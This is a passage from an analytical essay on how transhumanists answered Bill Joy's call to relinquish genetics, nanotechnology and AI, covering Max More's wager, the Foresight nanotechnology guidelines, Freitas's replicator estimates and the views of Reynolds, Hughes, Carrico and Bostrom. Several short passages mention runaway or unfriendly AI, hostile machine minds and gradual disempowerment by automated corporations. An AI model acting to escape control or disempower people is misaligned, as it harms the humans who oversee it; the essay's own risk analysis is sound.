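More took runaway AI more seriously than genetic engineering. He suggested it had received less attention than nanotechnology because AI seemed to recede with every step towards it. He said transhumanists had already addressed the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI" and granted that they had to continue doing so. He called for "preventative measures against rogue AIs" but didn't describe any.

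Joy had relied on Moravec's forecast that intelligent robots would leave humans behind. More thought Kurzweil's forecast likelier, in which people gradually add computers to their bodies and brains and become superhumanly intelligent. He compares humanity to a dominant company facing a disruptive invention. The company could try to suppress the invention or "embrace and extend" it, as he says Cisco and Microsoft did. For humanity, embracing the machines would mean connecting sensors, displays and computers directly to people's bodies and building the machines into their organisations. He argues that the faster and more continuously people did this, the less likely the technology would be to run away from them, and that there would be no "us-versus-them" conflict.

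Microsoft was an awkward model because its critics associated the phrase with adopting a common standard, adding proprietary features and using the differences to disadvantage competitors.

The larger problem is that people would have to absorb machine intelligence about as fast as engineers improved it in separate machines. This hasn't happened. In 2026 the most capable AI systems run in data centres, and people use them through ordinary screens and software. Companies have built AI into their operations, as More wanted, but hardly anyone has connected it to their brain.

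Economic integration alone may be dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about existential risk from incremental AI development, reviews several earlier versions of this worry. In Kasirzadeh's version, many AI-related harms slowly erode economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In Alexander's, automated corporations form sectors of the economy that don't need people. The continuous absorption that More proposed as the safeguard could lead to either outcome.

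Yudkowsky had hinted at a different reason for haste. If people must face greater-than-human intelligence sooner or later, he asked, shouldn't they do it as fast as possible to avoid a nuclear or biological war in the meantime? *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers this kind of reasoning the strongest argument for accelerating superintelligence, since a superintelligence that shared human goals would probably help people through other dangerous transitions. But it estimates those other risks at about 8 percent in total, similar to its estimate of 10 percent for AI. It also warns that haste leaves less time to learn how to give an AI the right goals, which could cancel the benefit.

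### The wager in numbers

More bases his ethical objection on a comparison with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet, because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward, whereas disbelief risks eternal damnation. More thinks Joy reasons in the same way: extinction would be terrible, so people should choose relinquishment if it makes extinction much less likely and requires little sacrifice.

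More accepts that inference but rejects Joy's premises. He considers the chance that global relinquishment succeeds "practically zero", and he thinks partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely. He also thinks relinquishment would do enormous harm, because billions of people would continue to suffer from illness and hunger that the technologies could relieve. He includes in that harm ageing and death, which he calls the "serial extinction" of humanity.

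A few symbols make it easier to see which of these claims matters most:

- *p* is the chance of extinction if development continues.
- *s* is the chance that an attempt at global relinquishment succeeds.
- *r* is the chance of extinction if the attempt succeeds.
- *q* is the chance of extinction if it fails, so that only the careful developers have stopped.
- *L* is the loss from extinction.
- *C* is the cost of the attempt in lost benefits.

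If development continues, the expected loss is *pL*. If people attempt relinquishment, it is [*sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*]*L* + *C*. Attempting relinquishment is therefore better when *s* is greater than (*q* − *p* + *C*/*L*) / (*q* − *r*).

For illustration, let *p* be 20 percent, the pessimistic end of Bradbury's estimate. Let *q* be 22 percent, since More thinks a failed attempt adds to the danger, and let *r* be 2 percent. Let *L* be 100 units and *C* be 2.

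| Chance that relinquishment succeeds (*s*) | Expected loss if development continues | Expected loss if people attempt relinquishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 20 | 24 |
| 10 percent | 20 | 22 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 20 |
| 30 percent | 20 | 18 |

When *s* is zero, the attempt requires some sacrifice, may increase the danger and can't bring any benefit, so it is the worse choice no matter how likely or terrible extinction is. The near-zero chance of success is therefore enough to support More's conclusion, even if Joy is right about everything else.

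If relinquishment has a 10 percent chance of success, More still wins with these numbers, but only because of the other assumptions. If *p* is 50 percent, as Powers understood Kurzweil, and *q* is 52 percent, relinquishment needs only an 8 percent chance of success, so 10 percent is enough. The formula also favours More by counting the full cost even when the attempt fails and others develop the technologies anyway. If the cost is counted only when relinquishment succeeds, the break-even point in the original example falls from 20 to about 11 percent. With a 30 percent chance of success, Joy wins in the original example unless the cost is higher than 4.

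More would certainly say it is higher. If *C* is 18, relinquishment only breaks even when it is certain to succeed, and above 18 it is never worth attempting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that economic growth could be worth so much. It considers a planner who can get faster growth by accepting a higher risk of extinction. If additional consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the growth. The planner tolerates much more if that value falls slowly, and more still when growth is faster. But the model measures benefits in consumption, and More cared at least as much about longer and healthier lives.

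The comparison so far leaves out the policy More favoured, which was to continue development, build defences and perhaps give up a few inherently dangerous designs. If that reduced *p* to 15 percent without any other loss, global relinquishment would need a 45 percent chance of success to be the better choice. Joy, in turn, could propose a narrower ban, such as one on self-replicating weapons, which would sacrifice less and might be more likely to succeed. More offers little evidence about the prospects of such a ban, because he applies "practically zero" to relinquishment across all three fields.

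### Survival and other values

Joy had quoted, as a warning, Nietzsche's remark that faith in science persists although the pursuit of truth constantly proves dangerous. More answers that Nietzsche liked the danger. He quotes Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra, who says the most cautious people ask how man may be preserved, whereas he asks, "How shall man be overcome?" More suggests that the "overman" who follows could be the transhumans who emerge when people combine biology with the technologies Joy feared.

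More's boldest claim in the essay is that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival. He finds "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and says people who value intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress and the search for knowledge could reasonably prefer the risk. In the wager, this means a very high *C*, perhaps above 18, and the argument no longer depends on whether relinquishment could succeed.

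But extinction would also end the search for knowledge, so someone who values that search has another reason to avoid it. More does not consider a temporary halt. Giving up a technology for thirty years while others work on defences would not be as bad as extinction, even if giving it up forever conceivably might be.

The claim is more plausible if it is about humanity changing into something else. In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a reply to Smith's message of 13 March, a list member distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of all intelligent beings that resemble humans. The member wrote that Extropians accepted that people might change a great deal and even become nonbiological, but would not support a world of mindless grey goo or a biotechnology accident that killed everyone. Nietzsche's talk of overcoming man fits that kind of change, but it doesn't address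 Joy's plague, which would leave no transhumans either.

More quotes a passage in which life declares that it would rather perish than give up overcoming itself. A person may make that choice for themselves, but most of the people a runaway replicator would kill would never have agreed to the risk. Neither the essay nor More's 1998 principles address this case.

As technology advances, More wants better philosophy, so that people stop judging new technologies by old myths, and research on emotion, so that they can use the technologies to "debug human nature". He thinks knowledge that lets people refine their own psychology could protect them from the corrupting effects of power. Such refinement would presumably be voluntary, and the hateful and power-hungry people who worried him most are among the least likely to volunteer.

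## The Foresight Institute's answer: guidelines in place of a ban

More had called for preventive measures against runaway machines but described hardly any. The Foresight Institute had been drafting such measures for nanotechnology since February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. It agreed with Joy that self-copying machines could do catastrophic damage, and with More that a ban would fail. More relied mainly on free societies developing the technology first, whereas Foresight also wanted rules on what developers could build and how.

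### From Monterey to publication

The guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999, which the Foresight Institute sponsored with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research foundation. Foresight lists twelve participants, including Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Greg Burch of Extropy Institute.

The group took more than a year to publish. Merkle attached a draft to his June 1999 testimony to Congress, and the participants were still debating whether it was ready for a wide audience when Joy's essay appeared. This weakens More's complaint that Joy had ignored earlier work, because the most detailed work on safeguards was barely public.

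In May 2000 Neil Jacobstein, the chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, led a discussion of the draft at a Foresight workshop. Joy, who had been invited, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Jacobstein revised the draft to reflect this and other comments, and the new version offers insurance discounts to developers who certify that they follow the guidelines. Foresight released it on 14 June. In Foresight's press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Merkle argued for a vigorous research programme, partly to "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes". More had made much the same argument five weeks earlier.

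### How the rules would stop a runaway

The basic rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Most of the other design rules are meant to ensure this. One is to make the machine depend on an artificial fuel or on a "vitamin", an ingredient that does not exist in nature. If a machine escapes with enough of the vitamin for ten copies, it can make them all itself or share the supply among its descendants, but either way no more than ten copies can be made.

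Another safeguard is to broadcast instructions to the machine instead of storing the blueprint inside it. The machine then stops copying itself if it drifts out of range or its operator switches off the transmitter. The guidelines also suggest programming an expiry date into each device and routing control signals through the whole device, so that a piece that breaks off cannot work by itself.

These safeguards would work only as long as the machine stayed as designed. A replicator that could evolve might stop needing its vitamin. The guidelines therefore call for encrypting any blueprint a machine carries, so that a single copying error scrambles all of it. In a living cell, a change to one letter of the DNA usually leaves the rest readable, and occasionally the altered cell does better than its parent. A machine with a scrambled blueprint could not build anything, so it would leave no altered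 descendants for natural selection to act on. However, evolution within a manufacturing system is only "discouraged", which is softer wording than in the basic rule.

Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written a master's thesis on self-replicating automata, was even more confident that mutation could be prevented. On 20 May, in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) set his comments between passages of Joy's essay. He recalled that *Engines of Creation* had left him depressed for months about grey goo, but he later came to think such machines were much harder to design than people had first thought. Nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half-century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one, and one that could run wild would be harder still. He argued that anyone who managed it could easily rule out mutation as well, with something like four-stranded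 DNA. He also cited the Extropian principles against Moravec's forecast that robots would displace people, arguing that people who understood intelligence well enough to build it could improve their own. He still expected some of the harm Joy wanted to prevent, predicting that humanity would "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

The guidelines would also limit who could have the technology. Anyone could use the products of molecular manufacturing unless those products threatened global security, but the means of developing them would go, whenever possible, only to "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines. Replicating systems would have audit trails, and developers would encrypt the systems' instructions to deter theft. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps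 "a bit too cautious".

In version 4.0, the Foresight Institute became stricter about replicators. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in 2004 that manufacturers did not need them. They said a "nanofactory" could use small fixed tools to make larger ones, and a tool taken out of it would be as harmless as an unscrewed light bulb. Under the new version, manufacturers should use no self-replicating machines, and any other use of them should be limited to "approved and controlled circumstances". Jacobstein also turned the rules into three scorecards, on which researchers, companies and governments give themselves 0 to 5 points for each rule. The participants still endorsed no treaty, but they now accepted that arms-control agreements might be appropriate for particular weapons made with nanotechnology.

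### Freitas on how fast replicators could spread

The guidelines contain no estimate of how long people would have to respond if a replicator escaped. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, supplied one in response to the debate over Joy's essay. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, uses "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the environment. The smallest machine he thinks capable of it has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slows the machines down, their total mass *M* after a time *t* is

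*M* = *M*₀ e^(*t*/*τ*)

where *M*₀ is the mass of the first machine and *τ* is the copying time. The first machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Growth on that scale takes about 76 times the copying time, or 7,600 seconds. In theory, then, one machine could consume the biosphere in just over two hours.

Machines drifting on the wind from a single accident would need about a month to cover the Earth, but someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

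Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat, so machines that multiply too quickly will cook the plants and animals they feed on. In the final doubling, the machines consume the second half of the biosphere. The table shows how long that doubling must take to keep the Earth's average temperature at a given level. The last column is for machines a thousand times more efficient.

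| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C, or 4°C above normal in his model | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| 27°C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 100°C, where water boils | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

Freitas estimated that climatologists would immediately notice a temperature rise of about 4°C. Machines that stayed within that limit would need about 20 months, which he considered ample time to mount a defence. Faster machines would produce more heat and be detected sooner. Much slower ones might escape satellite detection, but they would take many years, and inspectors could find them by sampling soil and water.

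This reassurance depends on the machines being inefficient. Drexler had calculated that an energy use of 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would leave almost no warning. Freitas replies that nobody has a design that comes close. Living things, after eons of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon they fix.

Airborne machines would leave less time. Freitas describes a "gray dust" that builds itself out of the air using solar power until it blots out the sun. Existing instruments would detect it at 1 percent of full opacity, only about 3.5 hours before the sky went dark. If better monitors could detect a hundred-millionth of the full amount, as he thinks possible, the warning time would be about 14 hours. His remedy is a fleet of non-replicating robots, which would have to be built in advance, with 88 kilograms of them at each of a million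 sites. They would sweep the atmosphere with fine nets in about a day.

Freitas thought an accidental runaway was highly unlikely and found deliberate attacks harder to deal with. An attacker could let the machines multiply in secret before ordering them to destroy. To catch the machines while they were still multiplying, Freitas considered using about 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Joy replied late in 2000 that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

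The paper ends with policy recommendations, the first of which is "an immediate international moratorium" on artificial life experiments in nonbiological hardware. Freitas defines artificial life here as autonomous replicators that forage for their materials, and he exempts software simulations and work with living organisms. He also recommends satellite monitoring for unexplained hot spots and a long-term research programme on defences.

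The moratorium is a partial relinquishment, since it would close a line of experiment to everyone. Freitas had ties to both the Foresight Institute and the Extropy Institute. Foresight's *Thinking about nanotech accidents* asked people to read his paper before coming to the May 2000 meeting. Merkle, Bradbury and Yudkowsky had commented on drafts, and Freitas and Peterson would both be keynote speakers at the Extropy Institute's summit in 2004. By then Drexler held a similar view, and wrote with Phoenix that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited".

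Freitas and Merkle support such a prohibition but oppose Joy's because they expect a ban on molecular nanotechnology as a whole to fail, and to hold back defences in the meantime. In their view, a ban on only the most dangerous systems would sacrifice little, because nanofactories could provide the benefits without them. Since criminals might break this ban, Freitas and Merkle also want monitoring and defences. If their reasoning is right, much of the quarrel with Joy was over how much to give up, which his essay had left vague.

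Members of the Extropian email list continued to debate the matter after the paper appeared. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often lacked them, but had several concerns about the analysis. Another member said that microscopic weapons would arrive late in an arms race, after nanotechnology had produced better fighter jets and nuclear weapons in huge numbers. People would have to survive those first, the member argued, so even if Freitas was right in every detail, his analysis did not show that there was "a safe path to nanotechnology".

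### The window of vulnerability

Glenn Reynolds, who sat on Foresight's board, argued against a wider ban in an online magazine, and Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* reproduces his argument. Reynolds suggests that dangerous uses of nanotechnology may have the advantage in its early days, but that people can probably contain them once the technology matures. He argues that the limits Joy proposed might slow constructive work and so lengthen "the window of vulnerability".

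Reynolds adds a premise that More's essay lacked, that mature technology favours the defence. But he offers no evidence for it in the passage, and his argument, like More's case for acceleration, depends on whether a ban would delay the defence more than the weapon.

Reynolds and Kopel (2000), in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, cite the treaty against biological weapons as evidence that it would. Drawing on a history by Ed Regis, they say the American and Soviet programmes both had low priority before the treaty. Afterwards the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own, because the Americans would probably keep their word and a secret programme could now bring a decisive advantage. This is a better argument than just pointing out that the Soviets cheated, because it suggests that the ban itself made cheating more worthwhile.

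Yet Reynolds and Kopel also write that nobody used the weapons, which they credit to political and cultural restraints. The Foresight guidelines similarly suggest that "moral repugnance" may have held back biological weapons. Governments can express and reinforce that repugnance through treaties, so the history counts against Joy less clearly than Reynolds and Kopel suggest.

In the same article, Reynolds and Kopel attack the precautionary principle, which they describe as a rule against trying anything new unless it is certain to be absolutely safe. None of the texts from Rio to Brussels is that strict. The guidelines that Reynolds had helped to draft are themselves rather precautionary, since they require developers to provide safeguards against a danger that existed only in calculations.

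Reynolds's longer treatment, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), describes four obstacles to a ban. A narrow definition of nanotechnology would leave most of the relevant research legal, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could easily hide the work, because its main tools were computers and inexpensive microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Officials would have to approve any research close to what was banned, which would slow science in general. Above all, the ban would have to be perfect, because one that stopped 99.999 percent of research would leave a few rogue states with a monopoly. The Foresight guidelines make the same point with a figure of 99.99 percent.

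The argument from perfection assumes that a few hidden projects could achieve about as much as an open field of research. They might if the research were nearly finished, but a ban that deprived them of money, colleagues and published results could delay them by many years. Reynolds himself acknowledged that a moratorium on specific aspects of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Drexler gave a different reason for haste. In *Nanotechnology*, a fundraising letter to Foresight's members, he warned that as equipment improved around the world, a nanotechnology project would become smaller, cheaper and easier to hide (Drexler 2001). He wanted the technology developed quickly, while secret work was still difficult. But projects would keep getting cheaper after the first one succeeded, so an early start would help only if the leading developers used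 the time to build defences.

He also took a lesson in openness from the passengers on the fourth hijacked plane. Having learned of the other attacks, they worked out together, in under two hours, how to keep their own plane from hitting its target. Drexler hoped for a similarly decentralised defence against the abuse of nanotechnology. This approach is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which developers encrypt their instructions and try to keep their designs from spreading.

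### The careless and the hostile

In the same letter, Drexler conceded that the guidelines "primarily address accidents" and that deliberate abuse was the harder problem. Reynolds also thought abuse was the real danger. Because the rules were voluntary, a careless laboratory could leave out the vitamin safeguard, and a hostile one certainly would. The rules are therefore open to the objection More had made to partial relinquishment, that it restrains only responsible people.

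The objection is in one respect weaker against guidelines than against a ban, because a laboratory that follows guidelines keeps working and does not surrender the technology to its rivals. And if Drexler and Phoenix were right that self-replicating machines are an inefficient way to manufacture things, careless companies would have little reason to build them.

Foresight proposed that governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow the guidelines should, if possible, lose access to patents, technology and markets. James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, wanted funding agencies, even military ones, to demand a pledge of compliance. Foresight expected later versions to become specific enough to enforce by law, with random inspections and stiff penalties, but warned that overly strict rules would drive research underground. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic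 Technological Threats* (2007), the transhumanist James Hughes later pressed for binding regulation.

Foresight modeled its guidelines on the American code for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 scientists called for a halt to some experiments, and in 1975 they met to draw up rules. Many private companies later followed the official version voluntarily, but it was compulsory for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and Foresight had no comparable grants to withhold. The halt is also an awkward precedent for opponents of relinquishment, because it was a small, temporary relinquishment that succeeded.

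Winning support for the nanotechnology code was harder. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation was an obstacle. The first company to back the guidelines was Zyvex, which employed both Merkle and Freitas. In 2003 the guidelines influenced an amendment to a nanotechnology bill in the US House of Representatives. The amendment called for a study of whether self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies, among other things, needed safety standards. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

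Jacobstein accepted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. As a defence, he proposed monitoring and an "immune system" of machines that would detect and disable dangerous replicators. He also accepted that an attacker might reprogram this system to attack itself, as in autoimmune disease. Joy had raised a similar objection to Drexler's shield in 2000. Jacobstein replied that natural immune systems are useful despite their flaws, and that designers could add layers of security and keep improving them. But the failure of a shield for the whole biosphere could harm everyone, rather than killing one person as the failure of an immune system does.

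Joy had moved closer to Foresight's position by then. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying in late 2003 that the technologies "won't stop themselves" and that people should do what they could to give "the good guys a head start". Jacobstein's fifth version of the guidelines, written in 2005, drew on comments from Joy and from a "Max Moore", presumably Max More.

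## Three transhumanist camps: libertarian, democratic and existential-risk

Hardly any of the transhumanists who discussed Joy's proposal in 2001 accepted it, but they disagreed about what to do instead. The libertarians who shaped the outlook of Extropy Institute wanted to leave technology to markets and individual choice, and saw the state as the main threat. The democratic transhumanists wanted public regulation and equal access. A smaller group thought mainly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and hoped to influence the order in which technologies arrived.

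The camps overlapped. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the existential-risk camp's main text, cofounded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. James Hughes, the leading democratic transhumanist, later became its executive director. Bostrom says in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, that he first presented the material in a talk at a Foresight gathering. He sent a draft, *Existential Risks*, to the Extropian email list in the spring of 2001. The camps also agreed that people have a right to alter themselves. When Hughes published an essay on the politics of transhumanism, one list member wondered whether the World Transhumanist Association, supposedly neutral or even social democratic, was using that right "to sneak in libertarianism through the back door".

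### Burch, Bailey and the market

Greg Burch, a Houston lawyer and the vice president of Extropy Institute, had taken part in Foresight's 1999 workshop on nanotechnology guidelines. In June 2001, at Extro-5, the institute's fifth conference, he spoke about the opponents of new technology. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001) quotes him as saying that Extropians could not accept limits on knowledge "imposed in the name of supernaturalism". He said they also could not compromise with political opponents, whether conservative or "progressive", because the limits these people wanted were incompatible with individual autonomy. He added that Extropians did not seek to force their plans on anyone.

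Natasha Vita-More directed the Progress Action Coalition, which the Extropians announced at the same conference. She told Angelica that many of the opponents' concerns were "valid to a degree". Damien Broderick, an Australian writer on the email list, called Burch's talk excellent but thought its rhetoric of conflict was self-defeating. Hal Finney had just told the list that Extropians should not try to vanquish their opponents. Hughes later warned in the journal Zygon that violent confrontation was becoming more likely because all sides believed humanity's fate was at stake.

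Burch's description fits people who object to altering human nature, but not Joy, who feared that the technologies would kill everyone. In April 2002 Burch told the list that the Extropian principles already contained the best available answers to such opponents, and that only "political and cultural action" remained. He admitted that the Extropians were poorly organised, but thought the market was on their side. Even if governments outlawed some research, he expected innovators to find ways around the bans.

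That was encouraging for people who wanted human cloning or longer lives. But if commercial demand can overcome legal barriers to a cure, it can also overcome legal barriers to a technology that really is too dangerous, and Burch did not explain how the market would produce one without the other.

Ronald Bailey, the Reason writer who had attacked the Wingspread Statement in 1999, also spoke at Extro-5. His Reason article *Rage Against the Machines* describes a weekend teach-in against globalisation and technology that he had attended in New York that February, where many speakers endorsed relinquishment. One speaker, Martin Teitel of the Council for Responsible Genetics, was told that precaution would both require and forbid field trials of a modified crop. Teitel said this was fine with him. He explained that it was politically difficult to say he wanted to "shut this science down", so he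 asked for proof of safety instead. Bailey concluded that such campaigners demanded safety tests as a way to ban the technology.

His alternative relies on many separate decisions by buyers and owners. He argues that, over time, people keep the technologies that benefit many of them, such as canning, cars and computers. He thinks the easiest way to reduce the power of companies that seek political favours is to reduce the power of the governments that grant them. He would protect the environment by turning commons into private property, since owners have a reason to look after what they own. His examples are fisheries in New Zealand and Iceland, and the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Between 1995 and 1999, emissions fell about 22 percent below the federal targets, at a cost more than 40 percent below the first projections.

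The sulphur example is better evidence for markets than for small government, since the permits had value only because federal law capped total emissions and penalised power plants that exceeded their allowance. It is also hard to see how property rights could contain a virus or a self-copying machine. Libertarians usually rely on liability as well, making people pay for the harm they cause, but the threat of a lawsuit deters only those who expect to be alive, solvent and identifiable afterwards.

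Bailey addressed runaway machines in his July 2001 article "Nanotech Negativism". The campaign group RAFI had suggested an international body to evaluate new technologies. According to Foresight Institute's *Commentary from Reason on RAFI report*, Bailey worried that fear of nanotechnology would "inspire authoritarian repression", and joked that not even rampaging nanobots could outgrow a UN bureaucracy. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech pro progress vs pro caution debate rages on* quotes a more serious answer. Bailey expected something to go wrong with nanotechnology one day, as it had with electricity, cars and computers, and thought people should "proceed by trial and error" and deal with problems as they arose. If such a body had existed in the nineteenth century, he wrote, people would probably still be riding horses and drinking whiskey for anaesthesia.

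This is Wildavsky's argument for resilience, and it has the same gap. A car crash kills a few people, and everyone else can learn from it.

### Hughes and global regulation

James Hughes, who taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, argued with the libertarians on their own email list. In *Why democratic transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) starts from a belief he thinks transhumanists share with liberals and social democrats, that the fullest expression of human capabilities is good. He sees liberty, equality and solidarity as means to that end. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) describes twentieth-century politics along two dimensions, economic and cultural. Libertarian transhumanists were progressive about culture and conservative about economics, whereas Hughes was progressive about both.

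Hughes thought the difference mattered for the dispute over dangerous technology. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, which was later put online by IEET, the think tank he directed, he argues that people committed only to individual liberty cannot respond well to public worries about fairness and safety. In an earlier version, he made the harsher charge that Extropians generally "waved off" catastrophic risks as easy to remedy or as acceptable given the rewards, and he connected this with a "millennial apocalyptic" belief in the singularity. Yudkowsky replied in January 2002 that the term was prejudicial and Hughes's use of it unjustified.

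The charge was too sweeping. It applies to Clark, who dismissed Joy in March 2000, but not to Powers and Bradbury, who took the dangers seriously in the same discussion, or to the members who argued over Freitas's calculations.

Hughes first wrote his reply to Joy in 2001, and a revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2007. He grants Joy more than Max More or Bailey had. He accepts that engineered diseases, runaway nanomachines and hostile machine minds could be catastrophic, and says that even a slight chance of such a catastrophe should be taken seriously. He recalls that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton proposed a limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Compton thought it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a higher risk. Hughes asks whether this was the right limit, but he does not answer or propose one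 of his own.

His case against relinquishment comes from arms control. After the Second World War, scientists and peace activists proposed that all countries renounce nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers refused, and no international body could compel them. Civilian reactors also posed a problem because they produced material for bombs as well as electricity. The United Nations therefore set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote the safety of nuclear power. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the agency increasingly had to investigate whether countries were using civilian programmes to hide military ones.

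A treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975, but it provided no inspectors. Talks on adding them began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. The United States rejected the proposed inspection system, saying it would endanger companies' secrets and biodefence research, but remained a party to the treaty. Hughes writes incorrectly that the Bush administration withdrew from it.

Hughes concludes from this history that governments will not give up a technology that has valuable peaceful uses. He says the only progress, "and that slight", has come from agencies that supervise the peaceful uses while looking for weapons. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI all have such uses. A complete ban would also stop the research that produces vaccines and detectors, and people might need the banned technologies against natural dangers such as new epidemics and asteroids.

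Hughes therefore wants new international agencies that could inspect laboratories and punish countries that refuse, with anything from economic sanctions to military force. Inspections would have to be more intrusive than those at nuclear plants, because a dangerous biology laboratory can be very small and dangerous AI research may have no identifiable site. Much of the monitoring would have to be automatic. He mentions Freitas's satellites for spotting the heat of runaway machines and the World Health Organization's network for detecting epidemics. He thinks the groups that track computer viruses could also watch for machine intelligence with a will of its own.

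The most practical proposal came from the Harvard biologist George Church. DNA synthesisers, which print genetic sequences to order, would carry electronic locators and block the production of dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Most researchers could keep working much as before, so his proposal is far less restrictive than Joy's.

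Hughes also wants authorities to review some research before publication and remove dangerous details. Joy and Kurzweil, one of Joy's chief critics, had already agreed on this in 2005, when they jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements to limit such publications. Their position is close to Joy's original idea of limiting knowledge, but applied to a single genome instead of a whole field.

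The arms-control record counts against the plan as well as against bans. In the talks on biological weapons, governments refused milder inspections than those Hughes proposes. He reports that neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" even of nuclear sites, and that the United Nations could not force Sudan to admit investigators into Darfur. If countries will not submit to inspection, a regulator fails for the same reason as a ban. Hughes concedes that calls for powerful global agencies may sound as quixotic as calls for abolition, but he replies that there is no other choice and that political change often surprises people, as the collapse of the Soviet Union did.

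He could have made more of one advantage of regulation, which is that it gives countries access to the technology in return for inspection. Under a ban, they would have to accept inspectors and give up the benefits too. But when developing countries made that bargain a condition in the talks on biological weapons, it became another obstacle to agreement.

### Carrico's objections

Dale Carrico, a rhetoric teacher who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, criticised the libertarians from further left and called his own position technoprogressive. In *Technoprogressivism Beyond Technophilia and Technophobia* he insists that "progress" is always political and moral as well as scientific. A technology is therefore not progress merely because it is more powerful, and people also have to ask who benefits from it and who bears the risk.

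Amor Mundi (2006) places regulation "between relinquishment and resignation". Resignation here would mean letting technology take its course, which is roughly what Burch had expected the market to ensure. But Carrico was also wary of governments. He thought the terrorist attacks of 2001 had provoked wars abroad and assaults on civil liberties at home, or given a pretext for them. A catastrophe with a new technology could presumably have the same effect, which gives Bailey's fear of repression some support from an opponent.

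In Amor Mundi's *Superlative Summary* (2007), a sympathetic transhumanist lists Carrico's complaints and responds to each. The respondent largely agrees with Carrico that libertarian dogmatism pervaded transhumanism because of the Extropians' historical role, and that transhumanists underestimated how much ordinary corporations, universities and governments would do to develop technologies such as healthy life extension and molecular manufacturing. The second complaint matters for policy because regulators can identify large institutions.

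Carrico eventually turned on Hughes as well. Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) calls democratic transhumanism "a presumably more progressive Robot Cult". Carrico objected to organising politics around a transhumanist movement at all, whatever its economic policies.

### Bostrom and the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thinks people cannot rely on the trial and error that Bailey favored. Bostrom observes that people learned to cope with predators, epidemics and car accidents through repeated experience, but an extinction gives nobody a chance to learn. He believes it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

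He calls this a subjective opinion and gives no calculation. He supports it partly with very general arguments, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves. The figure is therefore weak evidence about any particular technology. But he adds that even a 1 percent probability would justify serious attention, and that is enough to support his recommendations.

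Bostrom also tentatively ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He ranked accidental grey goo sixth because engineers could take precautions like those in the Foresight guidelines. Like Freitas, he worried more about attackers than about accidents. He thought a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it.

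Even so, Bostrom rejected a general ban. He thinks it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least when it needs no rare materials or big factories. Burch made the same point about the market but found it reassuring, while Bostrom finds it worrying. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. The ozone layer, for example, can recover even if a few factories keep making the chemicals that destroy it. But a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

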